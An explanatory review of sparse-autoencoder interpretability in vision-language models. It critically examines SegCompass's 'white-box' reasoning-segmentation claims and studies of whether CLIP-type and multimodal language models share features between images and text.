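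*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains for sparsity and performance together, then uses the resulting vision encoder in a small vision-language model with Llama 3.1 8B. Its steering experiment finds the features that a word activates most, then strengthens or suppresses them while the model processes a picture. Strengthening them moved the model's description toward the word, which means that features identified through text had a related effect on images. Steering too strongly could corrupt the output. As with VISTA, though, the finding applies to a model trained for shared sparse features. When the contrastive loss can match a picture with its caption only through sparse coordinates, those coordinates have to carry content common to both.

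This objection doesn't apply when the goal is to build something. *SAVERA* (2026) uses shared sparse features to join a frozen vision model to a frozen language model. A single encoder converts representations from the vision model, the text and a "bridge" between them into one set of features, and each of the three has its own decoder, much as in VL-SAE. Further losses pull the bridge's features toward the caption's, both for each example and for each feature's overall pattern of activation. If the features match at the end, the connection between the two models has worked. But matching doesn't show whether the features also accurately describe what the combined model does with an image.

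## How does SegCompass connect written reasoning to an image, and what do its tests show?

SegCompass also uses shared sparse features as a working part of a larger system, which reasons in writing about a picture and then marks the object an instruction asks for. In their paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that the features also explain the system, because a reader can follow the reasoning through them to the marked pixels.

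SegCompass gives "the mug that matches the plate's color and is closest to the sink" as an example of a hard instruction. If a photograph shows a kitchen counter with a white plate, two white mugs and a blue mug right beside the sink, the correct answer is the white mug nearer the sink, because the blue one doesn't match the plate.

### Segmentation that takes reasoning

Segmenting an object means deciding, for each pixel in an image, whether it belongs to that object. The result is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros. Many systems can segment an object from a direct description such as "the blue mug". In reasoning segmentation, the instruction describes the target indirectly, so the model has to work out what it is. ReasonSeg, the standard benchmark for this task, includes a question about which object in the picture a dog could wear to keep warm on snowy walks. In the mug example, the model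 has to find the plate, note its color, rule out the blue mug and compare the distances of the other two mugs.

Before SegCompass, researchers connected language models to segmentation in two main ways. LISA, which introduced the task, uses the first. It gives the language model one extra token and passes that token's hidden state to the mask decoder of SAM (the Segment Anything Model, Meta's general segmentation network), which draws the mask. Lu and colleagues call this "latent query alignment". Training can adjust the whole chain at once, but the only link between the language model and the mask is a vector that people can't interpret. It might encode "white and near the sink", or just "left side of the picture".

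Other systems, such as Seg-Zero, write the location as text. In the version used in *Revisit to Segment* (Yan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes its reasoning, then the coordinates of a box and a point for each target. A frozen copy of SAM 2 turns these coordinates into masks. Anyone can read the coordinates and draw them on the image, but Lu and colleagues object that such output is "merely readable" because nothing shows how the reasoning led to those numbers. *CoPRS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also points out that models sometimes make formatting errors or write coordinates outside the image.

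### From the instruction to the mask

SegCompass starts with a vision-language model that writes a chain of thought. Lu and colleagues built versions on LLaVA-1.5, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the kitchen photograph, the model might write that the plate is white, that two of the mugs are white, and that the left one is nearer the sink. It then produces special "concentration tokens", one for each of up to six objects the system can mark. Because these tokens come after the reasoning, their hidden states can take in information from the picture, the instruction and the reasoning through attention.

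A sparse autoencoder then encodes the hidden states of the picture, the instruction and the reasoning at one middle layer (layer 16 in both LLaVA models and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). It has 65,536 features and the same architecture as SAE-V, by Lou and colleagues. The researchers trained one autoencoder per model on 200,000 samples from OBELICS, the collection of web documents used for SAE-V, and then froze it. As with SAE-V, this training doesn't reward the autoencoder for activating the same feature for the pictured mug and the word "mug".

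The next component, the query codebook, is a learned table with a row for each of the 65,536 features. The system uses the codebook to convert the active features back into ordinary dense vectors, based on each feature's number and strength. A few Transformer layers mix these vectors and condense them into "concept representations", one for each concentration token. Once the autoencoder activates a feature, the codebook, which learns from the segmentation task, determines its effect on the mask.

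A small network (an MLP) then merges each concentration token's hidden state eₖ with the matching concept representation rₖ to form a query:

Qₖ = MLP([eₖ, rₖ])

Meanwhile, SAM's image encoder converts the photograph into a grid of vectors K, one for each location. The "slot mapper" scores every query against every location, using several attention heads:

Sᵢ = (QAᵢ)(KBᵢ)ᵀ / √d

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the learned matrices of head i, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. Two more small networks turn the scores into a heatmap and a confidence for each query. A slot is a query together with its heatmap. In the kitchen photograph, one slot should have high confidence and a heatmap that peaks on the nearer white mug, and the others should have low confidence.

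Finally, the mask decoder resizes the heatmaps and refines them against SAM's image vectors to produce the masks. The heatmaps and their confidences are the decoder's only input from the language model, so the instruction and the reasoning can affect the masks only through them.

The autoencoder never processes SAM's vectors. Suppose a "white" feature is active on the patches that show the mug. SegCompass adds that feature to the pool from which it builds queries, then uses the queries to search SAM's vectors. It doesn't use the positions of the patches to draw the heatmap. So a reader who traces "white" from the reasoning to a patch is following a connection that the system may not use.

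### How training combines rewards and masks

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_GRPO + L_SEG + 0.2 L_CONF

L_SEG = BCE(heatmaps, true masks) + 0.6 Dice(predicted masks, true masks)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes each location where the heatmap disagrees with the true mask. The Dice loss falls as the predicted and true masks overlap more. The system pairs each true mask with one slot, and L_CONF pushes confidence toward 1 for paired slots and toward 0 for the others.

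L_GRPO is a reinforcement learning loss. For every picture and instruction, the model writes eight responses, and each receives a reward:

reward = 0.7 × mask score + 0.3 × format score

Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The mask score measures overlap with the true mask. According to the *SegCompass* supplement, the format score is 1 for a single non-empty block of reasoning followed by the special token. The score is 0.9 if the reasoning exceeds 2,048 characters or has stray text around it, and 0 if the structure is wrong.

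No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is true. A well-formatted response with a mask score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.86 whether the reasoning calls the plate white or blue. Training can still favor accurate reasoning, but only to the extent that it improves the masks. If the concentration tokens can pick out the right mug without accurate reasoning, the reward does not discourage errors in the text.

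The researchers compared training modes using the 13-billion-parameter version. On ReasonSeg, a reasoning benchmark, it scored 40.1 with reinforcement learning alone, 59.3 with mask supervision alone and 66.5 with both. On RefCOCOg, which uses people's descriptions of objects in photographs, the scores were 65.9, 77.9 and 81.3. Adding reinforcement learning to supervision gained 7.2 points on ReasonSeg and 3.4 on RefCOCOg, which fits the researchers' view that it mainly improves reasoning. Replacing the largest version of SAM's image encoder with the smallest lowered the ReasonSeg score to 58.8, a drop about as large as the gain from adding reinforcement learning.

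### Accuracy against the nearest rivals

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in either. Papers average IoU in two ways. gIoU is the mean over images, while cIoU is the sum of all the intersections divided by the sum of all the unions, which gives large objects more weight. Suppose a system segments a table in one image with an intersection of 9,000 pixels and a union of 10,000, then completely misses a small mug in another, where the union is 200 pixels. Its gIoU is 45%, but its cIoU is 88%. *Seg-Agent* (2026) prefers gIoU because cIoU favors large objects and varies a lot.

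Lu and colleagues trained SegCompass on the RefCOCO family of datasets, including gRefCOCO, where an instruction can refer to several objects. They tested it on ReasonSeg without training on its images. The table compares SegCompass with the closest competing methods. HiMTok and X-SAM connect the language model to the mask through hidden representations, and VisionReasoner writes coordinates. Scores in the RefCOCO columns are cIoU.

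| System | RefCOCO val | RefCOCO+ val | RefCOCOg test | ReasonSeg test, gIoU | ReasonSeg test, cIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMTok-8B | 85.9 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| X-SAM-3.8B | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 57.8 | 41.0 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | – | – | 71.3 | 63.6 | – |
| SegCompass-7B (Qwen2.5-VL) | 85.3 | 78.3 | 81.0 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| SegCompass-13B (LLaVA-1.5) | 86.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 66.5 |

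SegCompass is at or near the top in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. On ReasonSeg, it beats VisionReasoner, which uses the same Qwen model, by 0.4 points of gIoU. If scores for single images have a standard deviation of about 35 points, the average over the 779 test examples has a standard error of around 1.3 points, so this lead could easily be noise. On one gRefCOCO test split, the 13-billion-parameter version leads the best earlier system by 77.3 to 77.0 in cIoU. The smaller LLaVA version trails UniRES, which is built on the same model, by 72.6 to 74.5.

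Larger models have since done better on ReasonSeg. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced the SAM 3 Agent, in which a language model reasons about the query and calls the SAM 3 segmentation model as a tool. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) lists the agent's test cIoU as 72.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 53.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SegCompass scores 64.8 with the same Qwen model. In Hamdi's own system, which scores 65.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash traces the outlines directly as curves, with no trained segmentation component.

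SegCompass is thus competitive for its size. This would be good evidence that a model can use readable features without losing accuracy, if the masks depended on those features.

### The "white-box" claim

The strongest case for calling SegCompass a "white box" is that researchers can inspect the features it uses to find an object. Each active feature has a number and a strength, so researchers can list the active concepts explicitly. They can also record which features contributed to each slot, and with what weight, then look at the slot's heatmap. These features are part of the path that is trained end to end, so they help find the mug, which an explanation fitted afterwards would not do. Because the image and the reasoning share one dictionary, the mug's whiteness and the word "white" can appear as the same entry.

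In practice, the image alone could add about 174,000 entries to the list. This estimate assumes that Qwen2.5-VL receives 900 image tokens, the maximum here, and that each activates 193 features, the average that Lou and colleagues found in a related model. The Transformer layers after the codebook then mix these entries repeatedly, so measuring how much "white" contributed to a slot requires a separate attribution method, which the paper doesn't provide.

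Lu and colleagues support the claim in part by counting the active features on four kinds of token: question words, reasoning words, image patches on the target object, and background patches. Target patches and reasoning words activate the most features, question words activate fewer, and background patches activate the fewest. This order holds across a range of activation thresholds. They interpret this as a sign that the features focus on the object and the reasoning.

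But the count doesn't show which features are active. The patches on the mug and the words about it could each activate 200 features with none in common, and the graph would look the same. The difference between target and background might also have little to do with the task, since a patch of bare wall probably needs fewer features to reconstruct than one with a handle and a rim. Showing sharing would require counting the features active on both the target patches and the words that describe them, then comparing that with the count for words about something else. SegCompass doesn't report this comparison, so its results establish only the weakest kind of sharing, in which one dictionary covers both kinds of token.

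In another test, they ranked image tokens by how strongly each one activated the autoencoder's features. The top few percent covered considerably more of the target object than the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The autoencoder had never trained on masks, so this result is evidence of what it responds to without them. But random selection is a weak baseline. The objects people ask about tend to be prominent, so any measure that favors prominent objects over walls and floors would also beat it.

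The supplement goes further and describes activations on image tokens as "tightly linked to the question". This is doubtful, because under causal attention the image tokens cannot depend on an instruction that follows them. If SegCompass puts the image first, as is usual, the image tokens activate the same features whether the instruction asks for the mug, the plate or the sink, so these features may mark objects in general but cannot identify the requested one. Running the same image with two different instructions would show whether the activations depend on the question.

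### What the correlations can and cannot support

The *SegCompass* abstract reports a strong correlation between the quality of the sparse concepts and the accuracy of the masks. The evidence is two scatter plots in the supplement, for the Qwen version on gRefCOCO. One compares the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the Dice loss for each training batch. The other compares how well the heatmap and the final mask each overlap with the true mask for each test example. The correlation coefficients in the figure range from 0.68 to 0.79, so one quantity statistically accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other.

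Reconstruction error is an odd measure of concept quality because it shows how much of the hidden states the dictionary captures, and a dictionary of unreadable features can capture them very well. The correlation also has plausible causes that don't involve the sparse features. A cluttered photograph may be hard both to reconstruct and to segment. Both errors may also fall during training, for example because the model's responses become more uniform. Researchers could find the same correlation after attaching a frozen autoencoder to an ordinary segmentation system just to take measurements, without connecting it to the mask.

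A correlation between heatmap and mask is expected, because training pushes the heatmaps toward the true masks and the decoder draws its masks from the heatmaps. The correlation also appears without sparse features in the group's earlier system, CoPRS, which uses a single concentration token and a heatmap but no autoencoder. Lu and colleagues reported correlations above 0.7 for CoPRS on all the datasets they tested. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade CoPRS's written reasoning for logic, relevance and agreement with the image. Better-graded reasoning went with better heatmaps and masks, so the link between good reasoning and good masks doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder either.

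### A way around the sparse features

The most serious problem is in the formula for the queries, Qₖ = MLP([eₖ, rₖ]). The concept representation rₖ comes from the sparse features, but eₖ is the dense hidden state of a concentration token. It can contain information from the image, the instruction and the reasoning, and it is the same kind of unreadable vector that Lu and colleagues criticize in LISA. The MLP could learn to give rₖ almost no weight. SegCompass could then segment the right mug and still list many active features, even though those features had little effect on which mug it segmented.

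CoPRS shows that the dense route is enough for good results, since it has no other. It is also the nearest thing to a version of SegCompass without sparse features. These are the cIoU scores of both systems on RefCOCO+:

| Language model | val: CoPRS | SegCompass | testA: CoPRS | SegCompass | testB: CoPRS | SegCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 71.8 |
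| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 84.7 | 69.7 | 76.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.5 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 70.7 | 76.9 |

SegCompass gains between 2.4 and 6.9 points over CoPRS. On the ReasonSeg test set, the Qwen version improves gIoU from 59.8 to 64.0. The gains are consistent enough to suggest that something in the new design helps, perhaps including the sparse features. But SegCompass also trains on gRefCOCO, has up to six slots where CoPRS has one, uses different loss weights, and adds the codebook and its Transformer layers. If each row of the codebook held 256 numbers, the codebook alone would add almost 17 million parameters, compared with 4.7 million in CoPRS's whole mask decoder. The CoPRS researchers also removed every image in the RefCOCO validation and test sets from their training data. The SegCompass paper mentions no such step, though this would not explain the improvement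 on ReasonSeg.

Neither the paper nor the supplement reports a run without the sparse features. The simplest test would be to set rₖ to zero in the finished system. If the masks hardly changed, the sparse features would be contributing little to them, and the white-box claim would fail. If the masks got much worse, that would suggest the system uses the features, though a network can also fail just because it wasn't trained on that kind of input. Training a new version without rₖ, with the same data and number of slots, would avoid this problem and show how much accuracy the sparse features add. Replacing the autoencoder with an ordinary dense layer of similar size would show whether any gain comes from sparsity or just from the extra parameters.

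The opposite experiment, removing eₖ and keeping only rₖ, would be more informative about interpretability because everything the language model contributed to the mask would have to pass through the sparse features. A loss of a few points might be acceptable if the list of features were complete.

### Features that may change their meaning

The autoencoder learned its features from the original language model's hidden states on web documents. Lu and colleagues then froze it and trained the language model for another 24,252 steps. GRPO includes a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2, that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of a reference model. The penalty doesn't directly constrain the hidden states at layer 16, so a direction that stood for "white" at the start of training may stand for something slightly different by the end, or for "the thing to segment".

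The masks would not show such a change, because the codebook trains alongside the language model and can adapt to it. Training may even encourage the change, since the segmentation loss reaches the language model through the autoencoder, and the language model can learn to activate whichever features are useful to the codebook. A feature that once responded to harbors could become a signal for "leftmost object", which would mislead anyone who relied on its old label. To test for this, the researchers could compare the images and words that most activate each feature before and after training. They could also report how much the reconstruction error on a fixed set of documents had grown.

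The paper doesn't check the label of any individual feature. Its opening figure connects the phrase "white ceramic bowl" to a region of a picture, but the phrase comes from the chain of thought rather than from a feature's label. The accompanying images of "activated tokens" show where activations are strong, but not which features are responsible or what they mean. In Liao and colleagues' ordinary dictionary for the same Qwen model, only about three in ten features labeled in both modalities had consistent meanings. If SegCompass's dictionary is similar, many apparent matches between the picture and the reasoning will be accidental. Checking a sample of labels would show how often a reader can trust them.

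The researchers also do not intervene on single features. In the kitchen photograph, they could suppress the "white" feature and see whether the heatmap shifts toward the blue mug beside the sink. If it did, and suppressing an equally strong but irrelevant feature had no such effect, this would be direct evidence that the system uses "white" to choose the mug. If the heatmap did not shift, the system might be relying on other features or on the concentration tokens. Changing "the plate is white" to "the plate is blue" in the reasoning would test whether the written text affects the choice.

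### What the heatmaps offer a user

The heatmaps are arguably more transparent than the features, because the decoder depends on them and anyone can compare them with the photograph. If the heatmap peaks on the blue mug, the error happened before the decoder. If it peaks on the correct mug but the mask spills onto the counter, the error happened in the decoder. If it is equally strong over both white mugs, the user can see that the system barely distinguished between them, which a single pair of coordinates would not show.

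Lu and colleagues give examples of this kind of diagnosis for CoPRS. In crowds of similar people, its heatmap often spread over many candidates with little contrast. Very small objects could disappear because the system shrinks large photographs and computes the heatmap on a 256 × 256 grid. A user who sees either pattern can then crop the picture or describe the target more precisely.

The heatmaps don't show why SegCompass chose one mug over another. The kitchen instruction has one true mask, so only one slot learns to produce a heatmap for it, and the other slots learn to have low confidence. Training doesn't teach any slot to mark the plate or the sink, although the paper says the heatmaps reveal how the model "localizes each instruction part". If SegCompass picked the blue mug, its heatmap would show the mistake, but the user couldn't tell from it whether the model had misjudged the color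 of the plate or ignored the plate and looked only for the mug nearest the sink.

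## Does the same concept use the same feature in images and in text?

A reader can follow a feature from a written sentence to a picture only if the model represents the concept similarly in both. Most of the evidence on this comes from the image and caption vectors of models like CLIP, and less comes from the hidden states of language models. CLIP-type models are easier to study because each picture's vector can be compared with its caption's vector, but they don't produce written reasoning as language models do.

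### Image features, text features and the pairs between them

Even after training, CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its embedding space. On average, two images are closer to each other than an image is to a caption. Researchers call this the modality gap. A sparse dictionary could represent the gap with a few features that mean "this is an image" or "this is a caption" and share all the others. Or it could have separate image and text features for nearly every concept.

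Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found something close to the second arrangement. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from CLIP and three similar models, using COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. They then gave each feature i a modality score:

mᵢ = E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

E stands for the average, so a feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these one-sided features accounted for almost all of the total activation. The strongest features stayed much the same whether the training data had five images per caption or five captions per image.

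If "bowl" has one feature for pictures and another for captions, something must still connect them, since CLIP can match the picture to its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such connections with a Bridge Score. For image feature i and text feature j, it is

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The average runs over matching pairs of images and captions, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of the two features. The score is high when the features tend to be active on matching pairs and point in similar directions. The strongest connections often link groups of features. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

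The Bridge Score helps find a feature's likely partners, but it favors common features. Suppose the image and text features for "bowl" have activations of 0.8 and 0.5 in 1% of pairs and a cosine similarity of 0.489. Their score is about 0.002. Two vaguely related features with the same activations in half of all pairs and a cosine similarity of 0.1 score 0.02, ten times as much.

Some of the split between image and text features may come from the autoencoder. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to guess whether a vector came from an image or a caption, many directions did little better than chance, even though their features were active almost entirely on images or almost entirely on captions. The cutoff that makes activations sparse can explain this. Suppose images of bowls score 0.30 along the "bowl" direction, captions about bowls score 0.24, and everything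 else scores around zero. The direction barely helps to tell images from captions, because most of them have nothing to do with bowls. But if the cutoff is 0.27, the feature will be active only on images.

### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues tested for differences in the directions themselves, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. For each of four CLIP-type models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2), they trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors, so that neither modality could influence the other's features. They then measured how strongly the activations of each image feature correlated with those of each text feature on matching pairs from COCO. They compared the directions of the correlated features by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

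Features that correlated more strongly pointed in more similar directions, but even at correlations above 0.8 the distances did not cluster near zero. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

Correlation is an imperfect sign that two features mean the same thing, so the researchers also used COCO's human annotations. They took 65 object categories with at least 50 images and 50 captions each. For each category, they independently picked the image feature that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it, and the text feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from other captions. The mean distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large are usually close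 to right angles, so the two directions are clearly related but far from identical.

Two autoencoders can also learn slightly different directions by chance. To measure this, Lee and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on the same modality with different random starting points. Correlated features were 0.168 apart for images and 0.170 for text, versus 0.560 between images and text. Chance differences in training therefore explain only a small part of the gap. However, for the roughly 4% of pairs whose features came out most consistently across training runs, the distance between images and text fell to about 0.27, so the average may exaggerate the difference for a model's most prominent concepts.

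Lee and colleagues suggest that common concepts might be better aligned because CLIP's training rewards similarity between a picture and its caption, and a concept that appears often contributes more to that reward. Training would then push "dog" toward a single direction more strongly than "colander". This explanation fits Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that consistent features tend to be the heavily used ones.

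The features may also differ in scope. The best image feature for "bowl" might respond to bowls of food on tables, while the best text feature responds to the word in any context. Some of the measured distance would then come from comparing two slightly different concepts. Comparing autoencoders within one modality doesn't rule this out.

### What one shared direction costs

Let φ be the image direction for a concept and ψ the text direction, both of length one, with cosine similarity ρ. The single direction that best represents both lies halfway between them:

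w = (φ + ψ) / ‖φ + ψ‖

The share of each vector's squared length that w preserves is

(φ · w)² = (1 + ρ) / 2

At a cosine distance of 0.511, ρ is 0.489, so a shared direction keeps (1 + 0.489)/2, or about 74%, of each vector's squared length and loses 26%. The loss is always half the cosine distance, so it would be about 21% for baseball and 13 or 14% for the most consistent features.

The loss is zero with two features, one for φ and one for ψ. Lee and colleagues prove that the reconstruction loss is lowest when every direction gets its own feature, provided that concepts are rare enough to appear mostly one at a time and the dictionary has room for two features per concept. The pictured bowl and the word "bowl" then activate different features, which is the modality split. The autoencoder is still doing what it was trained to do, because its loss measures only how accurately it reconstructs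 its input.

A dictionary with too few features must merge some directions, and it merges those that lose the least, which may belong to different concepts. If the directions for a pictured bowl and a pictured plate have a cosine similarity of 0.6, merging them loses 20% of each, less than the 26% lost by merging the pictured bowl with the word "bowl". Other things being equal, the dictionary will end up with one feature for bowls and plates in pictures, and a different feature will have to represent "bowl" in text. Making a dictionary smaller is therefore an unreliable way to get concepts shared between images and text.

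Adding a penalty for mismatched activations can force the right features to merge, but the shared feature still doesn't get both directions right. For a single concept whose activation is always 1, Lee and colleagues' formulas give exact thresholds for the group penalty described earlier. With ρ at 0.489, a penalty weight below about 0.66 leaves two accurate features. Between 0.66 and 1.22, the best solution is one shared feature that loses 26% of each vector. Above 1.22, the penalty outweighs the benefit of representing the concept, so the feature never activates.

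### Matching the features afterwards

Lee and colleagues address this by keeping the two separate autoencoders and matching their features after training. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of image and text features with the highest total correlation, then gives each text feature the same number as its paired image feature. Renumbering doesn't change the features' directions, so it doesn't make reconstruction worse.

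They compared this with a single dictionary for both modalities, with and without two alignment penalties, the group penalty and the Iso-Energy penalty. The Iso-Energy penalty, from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), rewards a picture and its caption for having similar activations. All versions used CLIP and had the same total number of parameters. The retrieval columns show how often the right caption or image ranked first when the researchers compared COCO pictures and captions by their features alone. The last column counts the object categories for which the best image feature and the best text feature had the same index.

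| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | Right image first | Categories matched, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 16 |
| One dictionary, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 18 |
| One dictionary, group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 29 |

Matching features afterwards works best here, although its lead depends on the settings. When the researchers doubled the number of active features to 64, the group penalty was slightly better at finding captions (11.8% versus 11.2%). Even the best method left 36 of the 65 categories unmatched. In those cases, the number of the best image feature for a category, such as "bowl", refers to something else in the text dictionary.

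One-to-one matching may be too rigid. When Lee and colleagues let each text feature correspond to a mixture of image features, the right caption ranked first 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching in the same run. This is consistent with the clusters that Papadimitriou and colleagues found around features such as surfboards. However, a mixture of features is harder to interpret because it has no single label.

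Correlations can also show whether a feature in one encoder has a matching feature in another, regardless of their directions. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) trained separate autoencoders on 21 image and text encoders. For each feature in one encoder, they found the most strongly correlated feature in another, then averaged these correlations, giving more weight to heavily used features. The average was 0.209 from CLIP's image encoder to its own text encoder, but 0.486 from CLIP's image encoder to DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. The average was also lower between SigLIP2's image and text encoders (0.171), which were trained together, than between DINOv2 and the text model BERT (0.233), which were trained separately.

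These figures cover all layers, and the early layers of an image encoder presumably deal with edges and textures that have no counterpart in text. In the last layers alone, CLIP's image encoder was about as close to its text encoder (0.220) as to DINOv2 (0.208). Language does seem to shape what some of the image encoder's features respond to. One responds to horses, skis, bikes and jet skis, which look different but are all things people ride. Cornet and colleagues found that other image encoders trained with captions shared this feature, while the vision-only models did not.

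### Could the dictionary be creating the split?

Dhimoïla and colleagues dispute the view that images and text use separate features joined in pairs. They assume that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and in text. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, so the team uses a very light penalty (a weight of around 0.0001) to favor those in which images and captions share features.

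They first tested this on artificial data. When each shared concept had a single direction in both modalities, an ordinary autoencoder recovered the true pattern of activations with only 29% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 52%. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 82% with or without the penalty, so the penalty didn't seem to create false shared concepts. If real models resemble the first case, an ordinary autoencoder could show a split between images and text that isn't there. In Lee and colleagues' artificial data, however, an ordinary shared autoencoder did well when the directions were identical. The two groups used different types of autoencoder and generated their data differently, so neither test settles what happens in CLIP.

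Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million vectors from each of six real models. The alignment ratio in the table compares how much features active in both modalities contribute to the similarity between pictures and captions with how much features active in only one contribute. A ratio above 1 means the shared features contribute more. "Recall lost" is the drop in retrieval performance after removing all single-modality features.

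| Model | Variance explained: ordinary | With penalty | Alignment ratio: ordinary | With penalty | Recall lost: ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.859 | 0.837 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.793 | 0.787 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 | 0.742 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 | 0.747 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
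| SigLIP | 0.788 | 0.784 | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The penalty reduced reconstruction quality only slightly and shifted most of the alignment to shared features in every model. The ratio rose more than tenfold only in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the others, so the paper somewhat overstates the effect when it reports a more than tenfold rise across models. In the smaller CLIP model, removing the single-modality features still hurt retrieval, so the shared features did not carry all of the cross-modal information. In four of the six models, shared features contributed more than single-modality ones even without the penalty.

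Dhimoïla and colleagues disagree with Papadimitriou and colleagues partly because the two groups count features differently. Dhimoïla and colleagues find that most features are shared and moderately active, while a few single-modality features are extremely active. These few mainly mark an input as "image" or "caption". They dominate a count weighted by activation, which could help explain why almost all of the activation looked single-modality in the earlier study.

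Removing the single-modality features also nearly closed the modality gap. Shifting the image and caption vectors so that their averages matched did not, so the gap is more than a constant offset. The shared features were also useful for editing. For example, one can search for a sapphire by adding the vector for "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby. Ordinary addition gives a vector unlike that of any real image because it brings in text-only features. Adding only the shared features kept the result closer to the vectors of real images.

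Lee and colleagues' two directions and Dhimoïla and colleagues' shared features may partly describe the same vectors in different ways. The image direction for "bowl" is a scaled-down copy of the halfway direction w plus a correction, and the text direction is the same copy minus that correction. One dictionary can store both directions, while another stores w as a shared feature and leaves the corrections to single-modality features. The second needs fewer features if many concepts have similar corrections, which would be easy to check by comparing the corrections for the 65 categories. They are unlikely to be all the same, because the constants in Lee and colleagues' separate autoencoders could have absorbed a fixed difference between images and captions, yet the directions were still far apart.

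### Inside the language model

None of these distances comes from a model that writes out its reasoning, and Lee and colleagues leave models like LLaVA to future work, so their results may not carry over. A language model applies the same weights to image patches and words, which could encourage it to represent a concept the same way in both so that later layers can process them alike. But CLIP's training never directly compared captions with the individual patch vectors that the language model usually receives.

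Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, designed a model to find out where in the language model image tokens begin to fit the features of language. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, froze both, and trained only a linear adapter between them, which multiplies each patch vector by a learned matrix. Because the language model was frozen, it couldn't develop new ways of representing images, so the adapter had to produce vectors that the model could already use. Freezing it also let the researchers apply the existing Gemma Scope text dictionaries at every layer.

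They measured how well the text features reconstructed the image tokens and how many features this took. They also took the three most active features for each image, leaving out very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels clearly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they ran the same tests on text that stated the relevant facts about the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. By then, reconstruction error had fallen, fewer features were active, and the labels matched the pictures much more often.

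Features learned from text alone became active on pictures of the concepts they represent. This is good evidence for sharing, since neither the dictionary nor the language model had trained on images. However, the model answered only 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA 1.5, which has a larger language model that also trained on images. A language model that trains on images may develop directions specific to them, which might be part of why it performs better.

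*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also finds a mismatch in early layers. The researchers took dictionaries from a text-only language model and trained them further on its multimodal version. Dictionaries trained on text tokens stayed closest to the originals, while those trained on image tokens, or on both kinds, rotated more in the early layers. However, Kravets and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3.1 8B showed that the depth at which images begin to fit varies between language models.

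Rajaram and colleagues found that the meanings of features in images and text matched more often in deeper layers of LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model did train on images. Individual neurons showed the same rise, so the dictionary can't be the only cause. The sample was small, with 250 features in total across five layers.

Liao and colleagues did not find this rise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where about three in ten of the features labeled in both modalities had consistent meanings at each layer they tested. Consistency can be hard to judge from written labels. One feature was labeled "Big Ben" in text and "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" in images, which could count as one concept or two. Liao and colleagues' autoencoders were also much less sparse, with 256 active features per token compared with about five in Rajaram and colleagues'. When 256 features are active on every token, many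 will be active for incidental reasons.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most of CLIP's features belonged to one modality, so someone tracing "bowl" from a caption to a picture would often find no match. In Liao and colleagues' ordinary dictionary for Qwen, most features had labels for both modalities, but the two labels usually disagreed. The same search would often find a wrong match, which is arguably worse than finding none.

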